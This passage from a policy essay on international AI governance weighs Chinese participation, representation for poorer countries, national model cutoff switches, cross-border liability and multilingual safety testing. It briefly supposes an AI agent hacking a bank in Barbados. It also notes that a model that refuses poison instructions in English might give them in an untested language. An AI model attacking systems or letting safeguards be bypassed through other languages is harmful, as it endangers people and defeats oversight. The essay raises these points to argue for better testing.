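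Chinese membership would be harder still. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards. Beijing has little reason to, given US restrictions on chip sales to China. China belongs to the IAEA, which suggests it can accept inspection by international staff, but it would probably be much less willing to accept inspectors who answered to the US Commerce Department.

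The best defense of OpenAI's position is that the United States may refuse to join a body it doesn't lead. In that case, an American-led body with fair rules would be better than a neutral one without American developers. But the Trump administration has not adopted the plan, so other governments would give up influence without any promise that the United States would join.

### A voice for poorer countries

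Most countries have no frontier developers and few people who can deal with an AI incident. According to the *World Development Report 2026*, which Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. A global body run by the countries that build frontier AI could easily neglect the rest.

Mottley said in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to influence the rules that affect them (Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). When an interviewer asked, she agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency.

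A national switch could protect Barbadians from a chatbot that had started giving dangerous advice, but it would not stop an agent in an American data centre from attacking the bank. To stop that agent, Barbados would need influence over the developer, either through another government or an international body. It would also need a way to collect compensation abroad, which the Paris Call's promise to clarify cross-border liability might eventually provide.

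Including poorer countries would also improve the tests. UA.News reports that Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles. A model that refuses to explain in English how to make a poison might do so in a language its developer never tested, and anyone in the world could use that language to get the recipe.

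Radio Generation reported that Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries test AI in their own conditions, and that a UN-supported network already has 27 training and research centres in five regions. Money and training would help, but they wouldn't give countries a vote on a new body's standards. Giving every country an equal vote on every standard could make the body very slow. A small governing council with reserved seats for countries without frontier developers would be faster, and any member could have the right to ask for a test in its own language.

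Poorer countries would also benefit from a global body because many of them have weak sector regulators. A health ministry with no AI specialists can't examine the model inside an imported triage tool, so it would gain more than the FDA would from reliable tests of that model.
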